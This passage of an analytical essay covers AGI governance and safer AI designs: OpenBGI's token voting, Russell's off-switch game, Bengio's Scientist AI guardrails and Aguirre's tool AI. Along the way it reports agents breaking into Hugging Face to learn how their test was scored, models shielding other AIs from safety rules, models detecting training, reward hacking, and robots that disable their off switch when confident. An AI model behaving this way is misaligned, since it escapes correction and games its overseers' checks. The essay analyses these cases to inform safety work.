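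OpenBGI, which Goertzel announced in May, has two parts. The OpenBGI Foundation is to hold what he calls "irrevocable governance" over the mission and the open-source code, while OpenBGI Labs sells applications in fields such as medicine and robotics through joint ventures. It is meant to be the largest user of SingularityNET's network. The structure is similar to OpenAI's, a nonprofit with a commercial arm, and Goertzel says it is how OpenAI should have been set up. He wants each part to have its own money and staff, so that the company can't overpower the nonprofit once it gets close to AGI. When he spoke to Shapira, he was still working out the agreements between the two parts.

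### Who could change the rules

Whether the promise is "irrevocable" in practice depends on those agreements. Goertzel's announcement doesn't specify who would appoint the Foundation's directors or who could sue if the directors neglected the mission, and OpenAI's history suggests that these details matter more than the promise.

Open-source code gives one protection that OpenAI's structure lacked. If the Foundation went wrong, other developers could copy the code and continue without it, as programmers have often done with other projects. But they would not get the Foundation's computers, customers or staff. The copy would be most useful if AGI turned out to be cheap to run.

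SoCal Linux Expo's *The Path to Robust deAGI* (2026), the summary of a talk by Goertzel, promises "on-chain governance of key system upgrades", which means that the network's participants vote on these upgrades through the blockchain. If each token carries one vote, whoever buys the most tokens has the most power, much as in a company with ordinary shares. Two common remedies are capping each account's votes and quadratic voting, in which an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens. The table shows how they work in an invented case with a cap of 500 votes.

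| Rule | One account with 10,000 tokens | 100 people with 100 tokens each | The large holder, after splitting the tokens among 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Quadratic voting | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cap of 500 votes | 500 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Both remedies fail if one person can vote under many identities, so the network has to verify who its voters are. Whoever does the verifying gains some power over the vote. Even a perfect count would represent only token holders, who are a small and unusual part of the population that AGI would affect.

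Somebody also has to pay for the computing. Goertzel told Shapira that he needed much more computing power but didn't aim to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic. He hopes to use server farms and spare capacity on people's phones and laptops. At the time of the debate, all ASI tokens were worth $541 million in total, about as much as the four biggest technology companies planned to invest every six and a half hours in 2026. The project could not spend the full amount, because most of a token's market value belongs to its holders.

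Home computers are also badly suited to training large language models, because the machines must constantly exchange updates to the model. A copy of the larger Apertus model is about 140 gigabytes and would take about three hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second. Chips in a data centre share updates many times a minute. Researchers can reduce the traffic, and a home computer can run a small model or test one candidate program among thousands. Hyperon might need to exchange less data, but its developers would have to show that at scale.

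For now, the movement depends on the companies it wants to replace. Goertzel used GPT-5.5 for most of the work on his honesty paper, with some help from Claude and Gemini. OmegaClaw could use an open-weight model instead, but that model was also expensive to train. Other funders of open AGI are small by comparison. Turner (2026) reports in *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* that the foundation's programme of grants and investments is worth $42 million.

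### A constitution for AGI

Goertzel has proposed governing AGI through a global constitution as well as tokens. *Participatory Framework for a Global AGI Constitution*, by Smitsman, Goertzel and colleagues, proposes that the world treat AGI as a commons. It offers principles and a process for writing a constitution rather than a finished text. The framework would ban military uses of AI, distribute the benefits widely and require respect for any AI that turned out to be sentient.

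A Global Governance Council, chosen democratically, would make policy, and a Global Ethics Council would advise it. Citizens, scientists, governments and developers would take part in decisions, partly through blockchain votes with caps, quadratic voting and reputation scores. People would earn reputation by contributing and acting ethically, and could lose it for repeated violations. This might reduce the power of money, but whoever designs the score decides what counts as ethical. Smitsman and colleagues leave open the questions of this kind of manipulation and whether countries would have to adopt the constitution formally or just endorse it.

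The emergency stop is the hardest part to reconcile with decentralisation. If AGI caused severe harm, several keyholders could together authorise an intervention under the Governance Council's supervision. But if the council can switch the network off, the network has a centre that someone could capture. Without such a centre, it may be impossible to stop. The number of keyholders required also matters. If any five of nine can stop the system, a faction that controls five can shut it down for its own purposes. If it takes seven, any three can block a stop that everybody else thinks is urgent. In either case, the stop works only if the people who run the network's computers obey it.

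No company or state has to join, and those in the lead have the least reason to. The framework is more useful as a list of the questions global governance would have to settle than as a way to establish that governance.

### The wider case for openness

Many people who have no interest in Hyperon or tokens also want AI to be more open. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, argues for this in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But he thinks the usual response, keeping the best models inside a few companies, creates its own danger, because those companies then decide who may do research at the frontier.

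Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which Claude could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. He also argues that secrecy is bad for safety, since medicine and aviation became safer as people openly examined mistakes. This is persuasive for safety research, because outsiders can't find a frontier model's flaws without studying it. The comparison is less persuasive as a case for releasing the models themselves, since aviation investigators can publish what they learn from a crash without distributing aircraft.

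Konwinski wants a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions share frontier-scale computing and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would fund it. It would not match the largest labs' budgets, but might pursue ideas that they neglect. Konwinski doesn't ask companies to release everything. Such a commons could let thousands of researchers study a dangerous model under supervision without giving anyone a copy.

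Besides the independence that Switzerland wanted from Apertus, open-weight models let people run a model privately, adapt it and keep using it after the developer loses interest. These benefits are substantial, and they come from the developer giving up control, which also causes the problems with open weights.

### What a developer can't take back

A developer that has released a model's weights cannot withdraw a flawed version or ban people who misuse it, because users have their own copies. OpenAI could withdraw its excessively flattering update, and Anthropic could ban the hackers who used Claude, because both companies had kept control of their models. Users of an open model can also remove its safeguards with further training and pass on the altered version. Before releasing an open model, a developer should therefore test it with its safeguards removed and consider what people may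 discover about it in later years.

The harm from a release depends on what it adds to the tools people already have. If an attacker can get the same help from an older model, one more release changes little. The harm also depends on how quickly others can defend themselves. A model that finds software flaws can help a criminal break into a company's programs, but it can also help the company fix them. Defence against a new biological virus is much slower, because somebody has to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. An openness policy may therefore be reasonable for some abilities and reckless for others.

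Decentralised AGI would increase the potential harm, since the system could act as well as answer questions. A government could order a company to turn off its data centre if an AGI there began to do damage, but it would struggle to shut down one running on thousands of computers in dozens of countries.

Openness could also make the race between developers worse. Open code may bring in more teams and make them more equal in skill, because they all start from the same point. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, five fully hostile teams run an 80% risk of disaster, and adding a sixth raises it to 83%. If shared code instead halves the variation in skill among the five teams, the risk rises to 90%. But teams that share their work may also care less about who wins, and if enmity halves too, the risk returns to 80%. Advocates of openness have to hope for this drop in enmity, which is the least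 certain of the three effects.

Goertzel told Shapira that he would double the speed of everybody's AI research if he could, because he expected to reach AGI before the big companies anyway. Each lab has a similar reason for racing. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) dismissed Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down as "dubious".

He defends haste as better than the alternatives. He considers the period between AGI and superintelligence the most dangerous, because people will be trying to use human-level systems for their own ends. During that period, he would rather many groups around the world had AGI than a few rival heads of state. He considers a wise democratic world government a pleasant fantasy. But there are options in between, such as a joint project of allied countries or an agreement on limits between the United States and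 China. These may be unlikely, but a project with far less money than its rivals is also unlikely to succeed.

### Whether superintelligence would be benevolent

If superintelligence tended to be kind, it would matter much less who built it or who had a copy. Shapira challenged Goertzel on this. They agree on much, including that a superintelligence might follow AGI within a year or so and could kill everyone, but they disagree about how likely it is to want to.

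The dispute begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Goertzel called the thesis dishonest and misleading, but when Shapira broke it down, their views were closer than his criticism suggested. Goertzel thinks a very intelligent system with terrible goals could probably exist, but he is less sure that such systems make up a large share of the possible ones. They agreed that what matters is whether developers will actually build one.

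Goertzel argues that people won't pick a mind at random, just as parents don't get a random child. In his view, goals develop along with the rest of a mind, so developers should design a system for compassion and then raise it by doing helpful things with it. He has five children and finds that a loving upbringing usually works. Shapira replied that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is inborn. Goertzel conceded that the capacity has to be built in, but he considers this no harder than other large engineering problems. The analogy is weaker than he suggests, because children are born with evolved human brains, and nobody has yet built the equivalent for an AI.

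Shapira himself expects AI's aims to conflict with people's as it gets better at achieving them, because AI and people share the same world. Goertzel called this argument childish. He expects a superintelligence to care as little about winning such conflicts as he cares about beating his five-year-old daughter at tag. Even if he is right, an agent can do harm without caring about winning, as a construction company does to mice when it clears a field.

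Goertzel says he can show mathematically that a superintelligence that starts out compassionate, and has the right architecture, will probably stay that way as it rewrites itself. His argument uses fixed points, which are states that a process leaves unchanged. A superintelligence might be able to simulate each change to its code and reject any that would make it less compassionate. But he hasn't been able to show that one that starts out nasty would become kind, and he can't offer the same assurance for a roughly human-level system, which lacks the power to run such simulations.

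OmegaClaw has already run into a small version of this problem. It sometimes misunderstood its user, and it occasionally rewrote its own code so badly that it stopped working. The team now has it try changes on a clone first. This is a sensible precaution against breaking the agent, but it won't catch changes that leave the agent working well towards the wrong goal unless somebody also tests for them.

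Goertzel's optimism therefore depends on a good start, which his programme makes hard to guarantee. He can give his own system compassionate goals and raise it carefully. But if he publishes the code, and Hyperon works as he hopes, anyone with enough computing power can change those goals before running their own copy.

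## Safer designs: deferential systems, non-agentic AI and tool AI

Ben Goertzel and the frontier labs disagree about architecture and ownership, but they all want to build agentic systems, which pursue goals by taking actions over many steps. Goertzel's Hyperon would be one. Several prominent AI researchers think that building agentic systems is the basic mistake, regardless of who owns them.

Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argues with Cohen and colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that these risks come from the two main methods labs use to train models. A model first learns to imitate human writing, including the parts where people lie, scheme or fight to survive. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for getting results, but developers rarely manage to reward exactly what they want. For example, a cleaning robot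 that earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt can earn them by covering the camera. Even a well-chosen reward can teach the wrong goal. A robot trained only in houses where the dirt is in the kitchen may learn to go to the kitchen rather than to look for dirt.

Whatever its goal, an agent can usually achieve more if it keeps running and controls more resources. As Stuart Russell, who helped grade the labs for the AI Safety Index, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An agent could therefore resist shutdown even without a survival instinct.

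In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents apparently broke in mainly to find out how their test was scored. That fits part of this account, but it is not evidence of a drive to survive. The labs answer that they can train agents to do what people intend, test them, and hold back the ones that fail, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The critics want a design that stays safe even if the training partly fails. Russell would keep agents but make them unsure of their goals. Bengio would build a system with no goals, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre would forbid a particular combination of abilities.

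### Russell's three principles

Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective and judge it by how well it achieves that objective. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes three different principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

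In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one payoff, which is how well things go for the person. Only the person knows what that depends on, so the machine has to learn it from what the person says and does. If the machine reaches for the coffee and the person shouts "stop", the shout is evidence that the person didn't want coffee.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works out what this implies for shutdown. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to stop it.

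Suppose an action would be worth +10 to the robot's owner with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows whether the action is good, she will allow it when it is and stop it when it isn't, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best to leave its off switch alone because the owner will use it only when the action would hurt her.

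Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 4, which is still better than acting. But if the robot is certain that the action is good, acting is worth 10 and deferring only 8, so it no longer has a reason to defer. The table shows the cases in between.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to an owner who never errs | Defer to an owner who errs 20% of the time |
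|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With an owner who is right 80% of the time, the robot in this example stops deferring once it is more than 80% confident. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. This behavior is less reassuring in a superintelligence, because it would have good reason to be confident about most things, and people might be in roughly the toddler's position.

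The robot's confidence may also be misplaced. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that estimates people's preferences with a machine-learning model. If people sometimes err, deferring is the robot's best choice only if it is uncertain, so a model that doesn't account for the uncertainty in its estimates may lead the robot to disable the switch. Even when the robot is uncertain, deferring isn't always its best choice, as the row for 90% shows.

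Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make the convenient assumption that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under their formula, somebody who errs 20% of the time over a stake of 10 would err only about 6% of the time over a stake of 20. This is plausible for choosing a house or a surgeon, but with very advanced AI, people may find the most important decisions the hardest to understand.

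A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owner wants is useless to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. They also found that extra deference reduces the robot's value more when it has more actions to choose from, and a frontier agent has an enormous number. They acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the owner's preferences only from her decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

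### How Scientist AI would make a prediction

Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. He is developing it at LawZero, a nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as depending on what a system is able to do, how strongly it pursues goals, and how intelligent it is. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

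*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail, starting with the training data. A language model that reads "this drug is safe" learns that people write such sentences. For Scientist AI, software would first rewrite the sentence as a record that a certain person claimed on a certain date that the drug was safe. The system would then have to use that claim and all the other evidence to estimate whether the drug is safe. Only measurements, finished computations and proofs go in as facts. This is meant to make the system learn to explain why people say things, including lies and threats, instead of learning to say them itself.

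The central component, the Predictor, then estimates the probability of a statement given some context. It can answer directly or get help from an Explainer, which suggests other statements that would bear on the answer. Suppose an AI agent wants to install a software patch at a hospital, and someone asks how likely the patch is to bring down the patient records. (The figures are invented.) The Explainer suggests that the patch might delete a file the system needs. The Predictor gives this a probability of 10%. It puts the chance of an outage at 60% if the file goes and 1% if it doesn't, so the overall chance is

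0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.069

or 6.9%. A guardrail compares this with the risk of doing nothing. If the records would otherwise fail 1% of the time, the patch multiplies the odds of an outage by about seven, and a guardrail set to block anything that more than doubles the odds would stop it. But if leaving the old software in place carries a 6% risk, the patch raises the odds by only about 16% and goes ahead.

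The third element is what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training. A system that forecasts elections and earns a reward whenever a published forecast comes true could learn to publish forecasts that discourage supporters of the candidate it predicts will lose. To avoid this, Scientist AI would train on a fixed dataset, and its developers would never select a version based on what happened after it gave its answers. It could still predict the effects of a forecast on turnout, as it would answer any other question. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make a long-running plan harder to sustain.

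### The argument that Scientist AI would be safe

Training is partly random, so it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

When all possible Predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training begins. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

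The reasons for thinking that R and C are small matter more than the proof. R should be tiny because a disaster would take many coordinated mistakes. For example, if a guardrail had to miss thirty separate warning signs for a disaster to happen, and a random Predictor had an even chance of missing each, only about one Predictor in a billion would miss them all. C should be modest because training doesn't reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers.

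The first reason holds only if the mistakes are roughly independent, and they might not be. One error, such as predicting that a certain virus can't infect people, could make a Predictor miss all thirty signs. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm caused by honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power. That is fair in an argument about hidden goals, but a hospital or a government would want protection from honest mistakes as well. They also leave out deliberate misuse, malicious prompts meant to trick the system, and the safety of any agent that someone builds around the Predictor.

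A related problem is how to tell whether a model's answers reflect everything it has learned. The Explainer has to put its reasons into words, and the Predictor checks each one, so a false explanation should produce inconsistencies that the training penalises. Bengio and colleagues admit that these checks can't cover anything the model represents internally but can't put into words.

According to LawZero, the theory shows that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. In principle, more computing power brings the Predictor closer to the correct probabilities, whereas it may make an agent more dangerous. But this holds only if the training works as described, and the software for the crucial first step, rewriting the training data, doesn't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what that software must achieve but don't give a finished method. Sorting claims from facts across trillions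 of words is a large engineering problem.

### What LawZero has raised and demonstrated

LawZero started with about US$30 million from donors, The Logic reports. In September 2026, it announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million for researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computers in Canada (LawZero, 2026). Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. Other backers include the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Nvidia, which also sells chips to the labs.

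BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* quotes LawZero as saying that it is a nonprofit in order to be "insulated from market and government pressures". Most of its money now comes from two governments, which makes independence from government harder to maintain. Ministers from both countries welcomed the project partly as a way to strengthen their technological sovereignty, which is a different aim from making AI safe for everyone.

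LawZero has demonstrated little relative to the money it has raised. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027. One experiment described on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Some could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers use in training. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently afterwards. That possibility is a reason to want a trustworthy checker, but the experiment did not test Scientist AI.

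LawZero intends its first products to serve as guardrails that check other companies' agents. A guardrail would estimate the chance of harm from each action an agent proposes and block those above a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) argues for using it alongside independent verification and operational controls. It also notes that some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems. A guardrail made from an ordinary language model might do the same for the agent it was checking. Scientist AI's training is intended to keep it from imitating that kind of loyalty.

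It is hard to say whether such a guardrail would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents' individual steps may have looked harmless, so a checker that evaluated each command separately could have missed the attack. A checker with access to the agents' messages to each other would have had a much better chance of catching it.

### Tool AI

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, focuses more on what a system can do than on what goes on inside it. *Keep The Future Human*, his essay and website, treats AGI as the combination of three properties: autonomy, or independence of action; generality, or the range of things a system can do; and intelligence, or how well it does them. He would allow systems that are strong in one or two of these, which he calls tool AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent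 but narrow. A driverless car is intelligent and autonomous, but only at driving. A chatbot that just answers questions is general and intelligent but takes no actions.

He would ban systems that are strong in all three until developers can guarantee that they are secure. Today's frontier agents are at least close to being strong in all three, and whether the ban covered them would depend on where regulators set the threshold.

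Aguirre (2025), in *Keep The Future Human*, calls for limits on computing power, stricter liability and comprehensive safety standards. Governments would first track and verify how much computing power AI developers use, then cap it by law and through controls built into the chips. He focuses on hardware because chips are physical objects, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. The cap would also have to be international, since a developer could avoid a national one by moving.

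If governments capped training at 10²⁷ operations, Apertus, the Swiss public model, would have used less than 1% of the limit. At the rate its chips achieved, a training run at the cap would occupy 100,000 chips for about a year. Newer chips are faster, but a data centre of that size would still be hard to hide.

A cap limits the computing power that goes into a model, which is only an indirect measure of the model's ability. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability each year, developers will need only an eighth as much after three years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. OpenAI's proposed thresholds, which use perplexity, track ability more directly, but an inspector would need access to the company's models to check them.

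Liability is meant to make developers weigh the harm they might cause when they decide what to build. Under ordinary negligence law, a company that took reasonable care usually pays nothing for an accident, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Suppose a company could earn $5 billion by turning a chatbot into an autonomous agent, with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a company that had to pay for it would leave the chatbot as it was. But a company with only $100 billion can't pay more than that, so its expected cost is only $1 billion and it would go ahead. Strict liability is therefore a weak deterrent to the largest disasters unless developers must also carry insurance, and it would be of little use without the caps.

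### The two public statements

The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, presents part of this programme to the public. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry.

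The demand is narrower than Aguirre's because it covers superintelligence but not AGI. It also leaves open who would decide whether scientists agree. Altman and Brockman moved some way towards the demand in their essay of 30 November, but they would let developers pass each threshold without a separate test of public support.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, is a broader appeal to keep humans in charge of AI. More than forty organisations have endorsed it, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen and Pause AI. The coalition is unusually diverse for American politics, and its members probably have different reasons for joining. SAG-AFTRA has its members' jobs to protect, for example, while Pause AI wants to halt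 frontier development. Agreeing that humans should be in charge doesn't commit any of them to a cap on computing power or to a particular design.

### Whether agents would earn more

An agent can do a whole job, while a tool leaves part of it to a person. If a company pays someone $100 to process an insurance claim, a tool that halves the time saves $50, and an agent that needs no help might save nearly the full $100. Bengio and colleagues cite Russell's estimate that human-level AI has a present value of around $10 quadrillion. That is more than eighty times the world's annual output, and investors would want even a small share of it.

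This objection affects Russell's design least, since his machines are agents and lose money only when they stop to ask. He replies that agents that misunderstand people won't sell. In a 2017 talk he imagined a household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the family's cat, and said one such incident would end the industry. Events in 2026 suggest that buyers are more forgiving. Anthropic raised a record sum from investors less than four months after it disclosed its models' break-ins.

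Bengio replies that much of what people want from AI doesn't require an agent. A Scientist AI could estimate which experiment would reveal the most about a disease, and a human scientist could then run it. Companies could also keep selling agents, and earning revenue from them, with Scientist AI as a guardrail. The guardrail is his most practical answer, but it gives up part of the original aim because the world would still be full of powerful agents.

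Aguirre argues that tool AI would still be an enormous industry. Under a cap, he says, companies would invest in making smaller systems better and more specialised, and would still need huge numbers of chips. He is probably right about the industry as a whole, but the frontier labs have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing because they expect much more capable models, so they would have good reason to fight the cap.

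### Turning a tool into an agent

Bengio and colleagues explain that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. A short program, like OmegaClaw's control loop, can automate these steps, so a system without goals can still serve somebody else's goals very well.

Bengio answers that preventing misuse requires separate protections, namely guardrails based on Scientist AI itself, tight security around the system, and law. The guardrail can refuse to help with a weapon, but a thief who copied the Predictor could leave the guardrail out. LawZero may therefore have to guard a successful Scientist AI as closely as the labs guard their models, which would be hard to reconcile with the public, transparent alternative that its supporters hope for.

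The same loop would add autonomy to a chatbot that Aguirre's rules allow. The compute cap limits how capable the resulting agent could be, and liability gives the company a reason to prevent people from building it. Neither would do much to stop an anonymous user from adding the loop to a downloaded model. Aguirre would have to accept that people will build agents out of tools and rely on the cap to keep those agents weak.

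Russell's machines are agents from the start, so the danger is that someone replaces their uncertain objective with a fixed one. He accepts in *Human Compatible* that a safe design doesn't stop criminals from using an unsafe one, and he thinks stopping them will take something like international policing of cybercrime.

### Competing with the labs

A safer design protects people only if developers use it, and a lab that adopts a slower one alone risks falling behind its rivals. The guardrail partly avoids this problem because a lab can add it to the agents it already sells. But according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would then have to keep up with the most advanced agents. The new government money is roughly US$215 million, about 0.3%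 of what Anthropic has committed to pay, mostly for computing, in the twelve months after September 2026.

Bengio plans to demonstrate the method on a small scale and then persuade donors, governments or the labs to pay for a full-sized version. He also hopes that if countries can get most of AI's benefits safely, they will find it easier to agree on rules for the rest. LawZero's theory doesn't show how much the checking would cost a lab. A guardrail as large as the agent might roughly double the computing needed for each action, or increase it further if the guardrail considered several explanations every time. A lab could save money by checking only the riskier actions, if it could tell in advance which those were.

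Russell's design, by contrast, needs no second system, but it is harder to add to a finished model because it changes the objective the model learns. The labs already train their models on people's choices between answers, which resembles his third principle. But the usual method turns those choices into a single score for the model to maximise, which largely removes the uncertainty that would lead a machine to defer. Restoring that uncertainty would require a new training method but not a new industry, so his proposal would be easier to try than the other two.

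Aguirre doesn't expect tool AI to outcompete AGI, so he wants to keep AGI off the market. He tells governments that fear losing a race to AGI that nobody can win it, because whoever built such a system first would not control it. A government that believed him would have no reason to race even if its rivals did. But governments are hard to persuade of this, since the companies advising them mostly say that careful developers can keep control.

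A more immediate test for Bengio's first products will be how often they block harmless actions. Suppose one action in 100,000 is dangerous, and a guardrail catches 99% of the dangerous ones but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. In a million actions, it would stop about ten dangerous ones and 10,000 harmless ones. Few customers would accept that many false alarms. If it wrongly blocked only one harmless action in 10,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms, which a person could review in a day.
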